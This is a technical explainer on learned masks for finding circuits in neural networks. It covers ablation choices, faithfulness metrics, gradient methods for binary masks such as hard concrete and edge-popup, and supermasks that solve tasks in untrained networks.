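# Learned masks for finding circuits in neural networks, and circuits that the mask itself creates

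## Neural networks, circuits and masks

A learned mask is a list of on/off switches, one for each part of a neural network. An optimizer searches for the setting that turns off as many parts as possible while the rest still performs a chosen task, without changing the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the algorithms that trained networks run, use these masks to find the part of a network that does a particular job. They then treat that part as an explanation of how the whole network does the job. This interpretation is doubtful because the same kind of search also succeeds on untrained networks, whose weights are still random and which contain no learned mechanism to find.

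### A network as a graph

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of other units by factors called weights, adds up the products, applies a non-linear function and sends the result onward. A common non-linear function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A weight of 2 from unit A to unit B means that B receives twice A's output, a weight of −2 means that a rise in A's output lowers B's sum, and a weight of 0 disconnects them. Weights start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a set of examples. This method is called gradient descent. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the units' outputs, called activations, change with each input.

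A network can be described as a graph in which each node is a component and each edge is the path by which one node's output enters another. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, count neurons, attention heads and embeddings as possible nodes and their interactions as edges. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, divide the network as finely as they can. Each of their nodes is a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes, and each edge is one non-zero entry in a weight matrix.

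### The parts of a transformer

The language model GPT-2 and its successors are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position has its own residual stream, which is the sum of that first vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and writes to it by adding its own result. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless another component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

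Each component writes by adding its output, so the input to any component is a sum with one term for each earlier component. A researcher can therefore cut the single edge from head A to head B by changing the term that A contributes to B's input and leaving A's contributions to all other components unchanged. Multiplying A's output weights by B's input weights gives the strength of the connection, even when the heads are many layers apart.

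An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At each position the head computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into shares that add up to one (the softmax function does this), and writes a weighted mix of the values:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

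Queries and keys thus determine where information comes from, and values determine what information is moved. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is the non-linear function. Each neuron has a column in $W_{\text{in}}$, which detects a pattern in the stream, and a row in $W_{\text{out}}$, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token.

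Layer normalization looks like a technicality and matters a good deal for masks. Before each block reads the stream, the model subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta ,$$

with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ learned in training. Take a stream with the four entries (10, −10, 1, −1), and set $\gamma$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so the last two entries come out as 0.14 and −0.14, which a later layer will hardly register. Now delete the node that wrote the 10 and the −10. The standard deviation drops to 0.71 and the same two entries come out as 1.41 and −1.41. Nobody touched the node that wrote them, and yet its signal is ten times stronger.

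### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a part of a network proposed as the mechanism by which the intact network performs a task. The most studied example is Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and the Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

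To support such a claim, one has to switch off, or ablate, everything else, which means replacing each node's output with another number. Suppose a node outputs 7 on the sentence under study, 5 on average over many sentences, and 3 on the same sentence with different names. Suppose also that the next node responds only to inputs above 4. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, so the next node doesn't respond. Mean ablation sets it to 5, so the next node still responds. Interchange ablation, which many papers call resample ablation or activation patching, sets it to 3, the output on the changed sentence, so the next node again doesn't respond. Whether the node looks necessary therefore depends on the replacement.

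Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They note that zero is an arbitrary value and that later nodes may rely on a node's average output as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name belongs in a given place but removes the name's identity. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how the choice of ablation changes the circuit in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a hand-written program, so that its algorithm is known exactly. One edge carries information that the model uses only for token positions. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge must be in the circuit. Interchange ablation replaces it with the same positions from another input, which changes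 nothing, so the edge can be left out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the kind of ablation partly defines the task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling disagree completely about the same neurons in pre-trained language models.

Faithfulness is how well a circuit reproduces the intact network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. For the name task the usual yardstick is the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one:

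$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the intact network}} \times 100\% .$$

GPT-2 small averages 3.56, and the 26 heads alone average 0.46 less, or 87% of the full model's score. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit by ablating edges instead of nodes, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the remaining circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model's average and still fail to match the model on many individual prompts.

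### Why matching outputs leave the mechanism open

Two systems can compute the same function in different ways, so even a perfect score would not show how a system computes it. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then ran each network on one string, replaced the activations of a few units with those from another string, and checked whether the output now followed the other string. Two units were enough in ten networks, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

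The same problem appears inside a single network. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical parallel sub-circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. A circuit that keeps one and ablates the other is perfectly faithful but omits half of the mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. In small networks that compute XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), it reports many perfect circuits and several valid interpretations of each.

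Circuits with different wiring may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models. The circuits differed in structure, but testing them on each other's inputs gave no reliable evidence that their computations differed.

Some researchers therefore want weight-grounded explanations, which describe what a network does in terms of its weights, not just its activations and outputs. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, contrasts recording how a model responds to inputs with inspecting its weights directly. Recording takes a large dataset, and for attention heads it tends to show which concepts a head represents without showing which internal features encode them. Gao and colleagues also criticize a popular alternative, which first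 learns a cleaner set of features from the activations and then traces circuits among those features. They argue that the resulting circuits may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's true mechanisms.

To address this, they trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that the few remaining weights can be traced one by one. In one such model, the circuit that closes a Python string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, all of which they draw. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) proposes a short explanation of when each weight should be active, and tests it on data not used to write it. Ablating the weight should hurt performance on inputs where, according to the explanation, it should be active, and make no difference elsewhere. A large fraction of the weights in these sparse models can be explained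 this way, which is not true of ordinary dense models.

Reading a circuit from the weights alone can also mislead. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares the strongest connections in the weights with the connections a model actually uses on the prompt "The team completed all". For one learned feature, the tokens with the strongest weights into it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to when the feature activates. Another feature further upstream actually drove it. A weight sets how strongly one node would drive another, but whether the model uses that connection depends on the input and on what else is active.

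### Found or made

A mask seems to offer the best of both. In the usual set-up, which Lepori, Pavlick and Serre (2023), in *NeuroSurgeon*, package as a software toolkit, the weights $\theta$ stay frozen and the optimizer adjusts only a mask $m$, which ends up as a list of zeros and ones over weights or neurons. For a mask over weights, the masked network computes

$$f(x;\; m \odot \theta),$$

so each weight either keeps its value or becomes zero. Lepori and colleagues use "subnetwork" for any subset of weights or neurons, and reserve "circuit" for a part that performs some high-level function. A subnetwork that solves the task looks like a weight-grounded explanation already, since every weight in it is the network's own.

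However, the optimizer chose what to delete, and deletion can start a computation as well as stop one. Imagine a network that closes strings through a node C, which responds to the latest quotation mark in the text. Another node, A, receives +1 if the earliest quotation mark is a double one. A third node, B, is on for every prompt in the task and sends A a −5, so A's total is never above −4 and A always outputs zero. Now suppose a mask removes B and C. When the earliest mark is double, A passes on its +1, and its weight to the output produces a closing double quote. Otherwise A outputs zero and the network defaults to a single quote. The masked network is right on every prompt with one opening quotation mark. It uses only the original weights, but it runs a computation that the intact network never performs.

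Mean ablation only partly prevents this. If the average for B comes from the task's own prompts, B is frozen at full strength and A stays inactive. Gao and colleagues, however, average over the model's general training text. If B is on for every prompt with a quotation mark and off almost everywhere else, its average over that text is close to zero, and freezing B at that value lets A become active.

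A circuit's score does not show whether the mask search found a computation that the intact network performs or assembled a new one from the network's parts. These two possibilities predict different behavior once the mask is removed. If the search found an existing computation, the kept nodes should have similar activations and attention patterns in the intact network and in isolation on the same inputs, and removing them should damage performance on the task unless other parts of the network can compensate. If the search created the computation, the kept nodes will do something else in the intact network, or nothing.

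The masked and intact networks also give different answers when the example network receives a string whose first and last quotation marks are of different kinds. A circuit that belongs to the intact network ought to predict its answers to such inputs, including the wrong ones. Gao and colleagues made this kind of prediction from a circuit that decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, so a longer list should dilute the signal, and the unpruned model did fail on longer lists. Wang and colleagues predicted that an extra sentence repeating "Mary" would confuse GPT-2 small, whose circuit relies on spotting the duplicated name. The model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede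 that one could have thought of such sentences without the circuit.

Masked networks sometimes fail these checks. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports pruned circuits whose nodes function differently than they did in the original model.

Some circuits are neither clearly found by the mask nor clearly created by it. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. Of the eight backups they identified, four already behaved much like Name Movers before the ablation. A mask that removed the regular heads and kept the backups would leave a working circuit that the intact network hardly uses, but that training may well have produced. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups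 come from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of the network so that the rest learns to work without them.

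## How a yes-or-no mask is learned by gradient descent

Learning a mask is a form of training. Both lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. Ordinary training does so through the weights $\theta$, and mask learning does so through the mask $m$:

$$\text{training: } \min_{\theta}\, L\big(f(x;\theta)\big) \qquad \text{mask learning: } \min_{m}\, L\big(f(x;\, m\odot\theta)\big) + \lambda\cdot(\text{number of entries kept}).$$

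Learning a mask can use the same examples, loss and optimizer as training weights, and *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) even calls masking a way of training. The optimizer receives only the loss of the masked network, with no information about how the intact network does the task, and it keeps whatever lowers that loss.

### Why a switch has no gradient

A mask with ten entries has 1,024 possible settings, and a computer can try them all. A mask with a hundred entries has about $10^{30}$, which is too many to try. Gradient descent avoids trying every setting, but it works only if a small change in an adjustable number changes the loss a little. Yes-or-no mask entries, unlike weights, don't meet this condition because they can only be 0 or 1.

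Give each weight a score $s$ and keep the weight if its score is above zero. A score of 0.7 and a score of 0.71 both keep the weight, so the loss is the same for both and its derivative with respect to the score is zero. This holds at every score except exactly zero, where the mask jumps and has no derivative at all. In terms of the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial s},$$

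the first factor carries useful information about whether the weight helps, and the second factor multiplies it by zero. Researchers have got round this by drawing the switch at random, by letting it take values between 0 and 1 for a while, and by putting a substitute in place of the missing derivative.

### Drawing the switches at random

Zhou and colleagues turn each score into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and then flip a weighted coin for each weight:

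$$p_i = \sigma(s_i), \qquad m_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i).$$

The mask still contains only zeros and ones, but the average loss now changes smoothly with the probabilities. For a single switch that is on with probability $p$, the average loss is $p\,L_{\text{on}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{off}}$, and its slope in $p$ is $L_{\text{on}} - L_{\text{off}}$. If the loss is lower with the weight on, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises $p$.

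With many switches, the average is again over all possible masks, so the optimizer has to estimate the slope from a few samples. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) reviews the usual estimators. One, REINFORCE, makes a sampled mask more or less likely according to the loss it produced. Its estimates vary so much from sample to sample that it needs auxiliary models or repeated runs of the network. The straight-through estimator uses the sampled 0 or 1 to compute the output, then computes the gradient as if the jump were not there. It needs only one run but gives a biased gradient.

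Zhou and colleagues trained masks for four small image classifiers with learning rates of 100, 100, 50 and 20, which they remark may seem absurd. The rates for the weights of the same networks, trained with a different optimizer, were about 0.001 or less. The mask rates are probably so high because the scores have to change a lot. Moving $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99, for example, takes a change of 4.6 in $s$. Zhou and colleagues also had no direct control over how many weights the mask removed. They gave every score the same starting value, somewhere between −5 and 5, and the final masks removed between 7% and 89% of the weights depending on that value. If the scores started too low, nearly the whole network was off from the beginning, and some networks learned nothing.

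Their method also produces probabilities rather than a single mask, so they measured accuracy by drawing ten masks and averaging the results. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) object in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* that the optimizer will probably never see the same subnetwork twice, even if the probabilities stop changing. For example, a layer of 1,000 weights with every $p$ at 0.5 has $2^{1000}$ equally likely masks. They argue that this variation makes the gradient estimate unstable and training difficult.

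### The hard concrete distribution

Louizos and colleagues wanted a random switch that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1 and still passes a gradient. They used it to compress networks, training the switches and the weights together. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, froze the weights of the language model BERT and trained the switches, plus a small output layer that turns BERT's activations into answers for a grammatical task. Each mask entry $Z_i$ has one learned parameter $\theta_i$, its location. (In this subsection and the penalty formulas that follow from it, $\theta_i$ means this location and not a weight.) One draw of the entry takes three steps:

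$$\varepsilon_i = \log\frac{U_i}{1-U_i} \quad\text{with } U_i \text{ drawn evenly from } (0,1),$$
$$S_i = \sigma\big((\theta_i + \varepsilon_i)/\beta\big),$$
$$Z_i = \text{clamp}(1.2\,S_i - 0.1).$$

The first line supplies the randomness. The second turns it into a number strictly between 0 and 1, and a larger $\theta_i$ pushes that number towards 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the samples concentrate near 0 and 1. The third line stretches the interval from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1), then sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1. Without the stretch, $S_i$ could get close to 0 but never reach it, so no weight would ever be fully off during the search.

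Take a location of 0 and a temperature of 2/3, the value that Louizos and colleagues used. If the draw is $U = 0.3$, then $S$ is 0.22, stretching turns it into 0.16, and the clamp leaves it there. If $U = 0.1$, then $S$ is 0.036, stretching turns it into −0.057, and the clamp makes it 0. The boundary lies where the stretched value is zero, which means $S = 0.1/1.2 = 1/12$. Solving for $U$ gives

$$P(Z=0) = \frac{1}{1+11^{2/3}} \approx 0.17 .$$

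By symmetry, the entry is also exactly 1 with probability 0.17, and in the remaining two thirds of draws it lies between 0 and 1. When the location is 2, the entry is exactly 1 in 60% of draws and exactly 0 in under 3%. When the location is 0, lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the entry exactly 0 or 1 in nearly half of draws.

These figures depend on where the temperature appears in the formula. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that multiplies only the random term by 2/3 and then adds the location. In that version, an entry at location 0 is exactly 0 in about 3% of draws, so the early masks are almost entirely fractional.

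Gradients can pass through the random sampling because the randomness comes from $U$, which does not depend on $\theta$. Once $U$ is drawn, $Z$ is an ordinary function of $\theta$ and can be differentiated. At $U = 0.5$ and location 0, for instance, raising $\theta$ by 0.01 raises $Z$ by 0.0045. When a draw is clamped to 0 or 1, the derivative is zero and the entry gets no gradient from the task loss. On other draws, the same entry falls between 0 and 1 and does get a gradient. Averaged over the noise, $Z$ is a smooth function of $\theta$. Cao and colleagues draw one set of $U$ values per step and compute the gradient from it.

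### Ranking the weights

Ramanujan and colleagues removed the randomness. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives every weight a positive score and keeps the weights whose scores are in the top $k$ per cent of their layer. They applied it to untrained image classifiers and never changed a weight. Write $w_{uv}$ for the weight from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, $Z_u$ for the output of $u$, and $h(s_{uv})$ for the switch, which is 1 if the score is in the top $k$ per cent and 0 otherwise. The input to $v$ is

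$$I_v = \sum_u w_{uv}\, Z_u\, h(s_{uv}).$$

The function $h$ has the zero derivative described above. The backward pass uses the straight-through estimator and treats $h$ as if it returned the score itself, which has a derivative of 1. The update is then

$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, w_{uv} Z_u ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The product $w_{uv}Z_u$ is what the weight delivers to $v$, or would deliver if it were on. If that contribution would push $I_v$ in the direction that lowers the loss, the score goes up. The rule updates weights that are off as well as weights that are on, so a weight can return to the subnetwork after the algorithm has dropped it.

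Suppose a layer can keep only one of two weights into neuron $v$, and that raising $I_v$ by one unit would lower the loss by 2, so $\partial L/\partial I_v = -2$. Weight $j$ is on with a score of 0.50 and contributes −0.1 to $I_v$. Weight $i$ is off with a score of 0.45 and would contribute +0.3. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the score of $i$ rises to 0.51 and the score of $j$ falls to 0.48, so $i$ replaces $j$. This raises $I_v$ by 0.4 and lowers the loss by about 0.8.

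Ramanujan and colleagues prove that this is no accident of the numbers. If $i$ replaces $j$, then $i$ ranked below $j$ before the update and above it afterwards, so its score must have gained more:

$$-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, w_{iv}Z_i \;>\; -\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, w_{jv}Z_j
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,\big(w_{iv}Z_i - w_{jv}Z_j\big) < 0 .$$

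The bracket on the right is the change in $I_v$ that the swap causes, so the whole expression is approximately the change in the loss, and the loss on that batch goes down. An appendix extends the proof to any number of swaps within one layer. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, the change in the input is small, and the rest of the subnetwork stays fixed. In practice, a swap can be a large change, because a weight goes from zero to its full value in one step, and swaps happen in many layers at once. The theorem explains why the rule tends to work, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss falls at every step.

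The same idea is still in use for circuits. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, published in 2026, searches for a set of exactly $k$ attention heads, ranking heads from all layers together. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) computes a soft score $s = \sigma(w/T)$ for each head from a learned number $w$ and defines the switch as

$$m = \text{hard}(s) + s - \text{stopgrad}(s),$$

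where hard($s$) is 1 for the top $k$ heads, and stopgrad returns its input but counts as a constant when the computer takes derivatives. The last two terms cancel, so the network runs with a strict 0 or 1, while the gradient flows through the middle term. The temperature $T$ falls from 1.0 to 0.1 during the search. Heads close to the borderline then get larger gradients, and heads far from it get almost none, so the choice settles.

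Gao and colleagues, whose string-closing circuit appeared above, apply a step function to each node's score. In the backward pass, they replace its derivative with that of the sigmoid. Their networks also run with masks of only zeros and ones throughout the search, but the gradient is that of a slightly different function. The hard concrete method computes a correct gradient, but for networks whose mask values are often between zero and one.

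### Paying for size

Edge-popup fixes the size of the subnetwork in advance. The other methods need a reason to switch anything off, because a mask of all ones reproduces the intact network and may already have a low loss. The usual reason is a penalty on the number of entries that are not zero. Under the hard concrete distribution that number is random, but its expected value has a simple formula. Cao and colleagues write it as a share of all $d$ entries:

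$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i P(Z_i \neq 0), \qquad P(Z_i \neq 0) = \sigma(\theta_i + \beta\log 11).$$

The 11 is the ratio of 1.1 to 0.1, the two numbers that set the stretch. At a temperature of 2/3, each term is $\sigma(\theta_i + 1.6)$. When the location $\theta_i$ is 0, the term is 0.83, which is one minus the 0.17 chance of an exact zero. The formula's gradient is never zero, so the penalty keeps pushing a location down even on draws where the clamp blocks the gradient from the task. The penalty depends on whether an entry is non-zero and not on its size, whereas penalties on the size of weights shrink the ones that remain.

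The search then minimizes the loss plus $\lambda R(\theta)$. Removing one entry out of $d$ lowers the penalty by $\lambda/d$. With 1,000 entries and $\lambda = 1$, an entry is worth keeping only if its removal would raise the loss by more than 0.001. Cao and colleagues hold $\lambda$ at 0 for the first quarter of the search, so the early steps minimize only the task loss. They raise $\lambda$ linearly over the next half and keep it at its maximum for the last quarter. They tried maximum values of 1, 5, 25 and 125, and concluded that 125 seemed to impose too much sparsity.

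A fixed $\lambda$ doesn't say how sparse the result will be, and a researcher who wants to compare circuits of equal size has to try several values. Bhaskar and colleagues aim at a target instead. If $s$ is now the current sparsity, the share of edges that the mask removes, and $t$ the target, they add

$$\lambda_1 (t-s) + \lambda_2 (t-s)^2$$

to the loss. The optimizer lowers the total by adjusting the mask and at the same time raises it by adjusting $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, a device known as a Lagrangian. While the mask is too dense, $t-s$ is positive, so $\lambda_1$ grows and density becomes more expensive. If the mask becomes too sparse, the sign flips and $\lambda_1$ shrinks. The linear term lets the sparsity shoot past the target on occasion, which stops it from trailing behind by a constant amount. In the runs on GPT-2 small the target rose from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000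 steps. Runs usually settled a little below $t$, so they often set its final value above 1. No mask can remove more than everything, so the gap never closes and the pressure never lets up.

### Rounding, and the gap it opens

A hard concrete search ends with a list of locations, and the searcher still has to turn them into a yes or a no. Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and compute

$$\hat z = \text{clamp}\big(1.2\,\sigma(\theta) - 0.1\big).$$

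This gives 0 for locations below about −2.4, 1 for locations above 2.4, and a fraction for locations in between. Fractions are harmless in compression, where the weights can change anyway. In a circuit, however, a mask value of 0.5 makes a weight of 2 act as a weight of 1, which the intact network does not contain.

Circuit searches therefore round the mask values to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues use the average mask value as the share of entries to keep, then look for the threshold that keeps exactly that share, which usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) looks for the threshold that removes about 98% of the edges. Neither method checks that the remaining edges form a working circuit, and the 2025 paper notes that its procedure doesn't force a viable path from the start of the network to the end.

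Rounding can also change the computation. Suppose a neuron responds only when its total input is above 3. Two edges feed it, each would deliver 4 if fully on, and the search ends with both mask values at 0.5. The total is then 4, and the neuron responds weakly. Rounding with a threshold of 0.4 keeps both edges and doubles the total to 8, while a threshold of 0.6 removes both, so the neuron doesn't respond. The final loss of the search was measured with both edges half on, so it doesn't apply to either rounded network.

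*S^3martCirc* (2026) gives each node of a language model three probabilities that add up to one: that the node is unimportant, that it only passes information along, and that it does some computation of its own. The search uses these soft values, and only the evaluation uses hard assignments. A node whose last two probabilities add up to 0.51 therefore enters the circuit and one at 0.49 stays out, although the search treated them almost identically.

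The remedy is to measure the loss again after rounding. After the search, Gao and colleagues choose the number of nodes by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of candidate sizes to find the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15.

### What the searcher chooses

Several decisions made before the optimizer starts partly determine what it can find, including what each switch controls. Cao and colleagues masked 72 weight matrices of 768 by 768 entries each. With one switch per matrix the mask has 72 entries, with one per neuron about 55,000, and with one per weight about 42 million. They count each switch as one bit, so finer masks give the optimizer far more room to create a solution of its own. Some methods combine levels. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), one switch controls a whole MLP block and others control its neurons, and turning off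 the block turns off every neuron in it.

Another decision is the loss. A task loss rewards the masked network for right answers. Cao and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both use one. An output-matching loss rewards it for giving the intact network's answers, right or wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities $p_G$ of the full model and $p_C$ of the circuit agree for every token $y$:

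$$D = \sum_y p_G(y)\,\log\frac{p_G(y)}{p_C(y)} .$$

Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.7 and "John" 0.3, and "Mary" is right. A circuit that copies these probabilities has a task loss of 0.36 and a divergence of 0. A circuit that gives "Mary" 0.99 has a task loss of 0.01 and a divergence of 0.78. Minimizing the task loss therefore favors a circuit that outperforms the network it is supposed to explain. Matching the model's outputs rules this out on the examples used in the search, but different mechanisms can still produce the same outputs. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes DiscoGP as adding a term that favors circuits whose removal leaves the network bad at the task. This discourages circuits that merely duplicate something the network does elsewhere.

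A mask can overfit to its training examples, as weights can, whichever loss is used. Zhou and colleagues saw significant overfitting in their two deepest networks and had to stop the search early. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier researchers tested circuits on the same examples they had used to find them, and keep separate examples for their own final test.

The searcher also chooses the kind of ablation. Bhaskar and colleagues build interchange ablation into the mask itself. For an edge from node $j$ to node $i$, they blend the normal output $y_j$ with the output $\tilde y_j$ on the changed input:

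$$z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j .$$

A mask value of 1 leaves the edge unchanged, 0 applies a full interchange ablation, and a fraction mixes the two. Each node then needs its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the method has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream.

The choice of ablation affects which circuit the mask finds in the string-closing network imagined earlier, where node C closes the string and node B keeps node A silent. Under zero ablation, a mask that keeps only C and a mask that keeps only A are both right on every prompt with one opening quotation mark, and they are the same size. On those prompts, neither a task loss nor an output-matching loss favours C, the node that the intact network uses. Under interchange ablation with another prompt from the task, or mean ablation over the task, B stays on even when the mask deletes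 it. The mask that keeps only A then fails, and the gradient favours C.

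## Masks that solve tasks in untrained networks

In the imagined network that closes strings, training could have left behind the unused node A. An untrained network has no such leftovers, and on a task with ten possible answers it is right about one time in ten. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues found that deleting some of an untrained network's random weights, without changing the others, can make the network right far more often. They called a mask that does this a supermask.

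### How the supermask turned up

Researchers found masks that solve tasks in untrained networks while studying the lottery ticket procedure of Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin. That procedure trains a network, deletes the weights that ended up smallest, resets the rest to their random values from before training, and trains again. Frankle and Carbin reported that such networks still learned well with 95% or more of their weights deleted, but only if each remaining weight was reset to its own original value. With new random values, the same connections learned poorly. They compared the surviving combination of connections and values to a winning lottery ticket.

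Zhou and colleagues varied the steps of this procedure one at a time. They used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and three convolutional networks, Conv2, Conv4 and Conv6, that sort photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every place in an image. The four networks have between 266,000 and 4.3 million weights.

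The remaining weights worked about as well with fresh random values as with their original ones, as long as each weight kept its original sign. Replacing every remaining weight in a layer with a signed constant also worked. The constant was $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$, matching the weight's original sign, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the layer's initial weights. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights 0.03, −0.21 and 0.12 become 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1.

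Freezing the deleted weights at their initial values instead of at zero made the networks significantly worse, except at high levels of pruning. Zhou and colleagues suspected that zero is a good value because training was already moving those weights towards it. For example, the procedure deletes a weight that starts at 0.20 and ends at 0.02, because its final value is among the smallest. Zero is much closer to that final value than 0.20 is. To test this explanation, they set a deleted weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise left it at its initial value. The resulting networks matched the original procedure when they had lost few weights and beat it when they had lost many. Doing the reverse, zeroing the weights that had moved away from zero, was worse than zeroing the same number at random.

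*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* claims that masking is a form of training. A mask can only keep each weight or set it to zero, but a good mask chooses whichever brings the weight closer to the value training would have given it. If so, a mask should help even when no training follows. The paper's evidence is that applying the lottery ticket mask to the original untrained digit network gave nearly 40% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. The mask came from a trained copy of the network, so it did carry some information about digits, but only one yes or no per weight.

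A slightly different rule did much better. It keeps the weights that ended up large and didn't change sign during training. Masks from this rule reached 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. With signed constants in place of the initial weights, they reached 86% and 41%.

### Masks learned from scratch

Zhou and colleagues next skipped training the weights and instead learned the mask by gradient descent, using the weighted coin flips described above. With these masks applied to their initial weights, the networks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10.

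One more change, dynamic rescaling, brought them close to trained networks. Deleting weights makes the sums that reach the next layer smaller, so at each step Zhou and colleagues multiplied a layer's weights by its total number of weights divided by the number that the mask keeps. If the mask keeps 250 weights out of 1,000, those 250 grow by a factor of four. Rescaling preserves the signs and relative sizes of the weights, but the masked network no longer runs on exactly the weights it started with. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, each for the best share of weights removed and averaged over at least four runs.

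| Network and dataset | Simple rule, signed constants | Learned mask, initial weights | Learned mask, signed constants, rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 86.3 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Conv2, CIFAR-10 | 37.4 | 64.4 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Conv4, CIFAR-10 | 39.7 | 65.4 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Conv6, CIFAR-10 | 41.0 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

Rescaling made little difference for Conv2 but added 11 points for Conv6, the deepest network, where the shrinking builds up over more layers. The best mask slightly outperformed trained weights on MNIST but stayed two to three points behind them on CIFAR-10.

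### Edge-popup and ImageNet

Within the year, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the coin flips with edge-popup, which ranks the weights by a learned score. They also proposed that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network with the same number of weights. Later papers call such a subnetwork a strong lottery ticket. The standard is stricter than for a supermask, which only has to beat chance.

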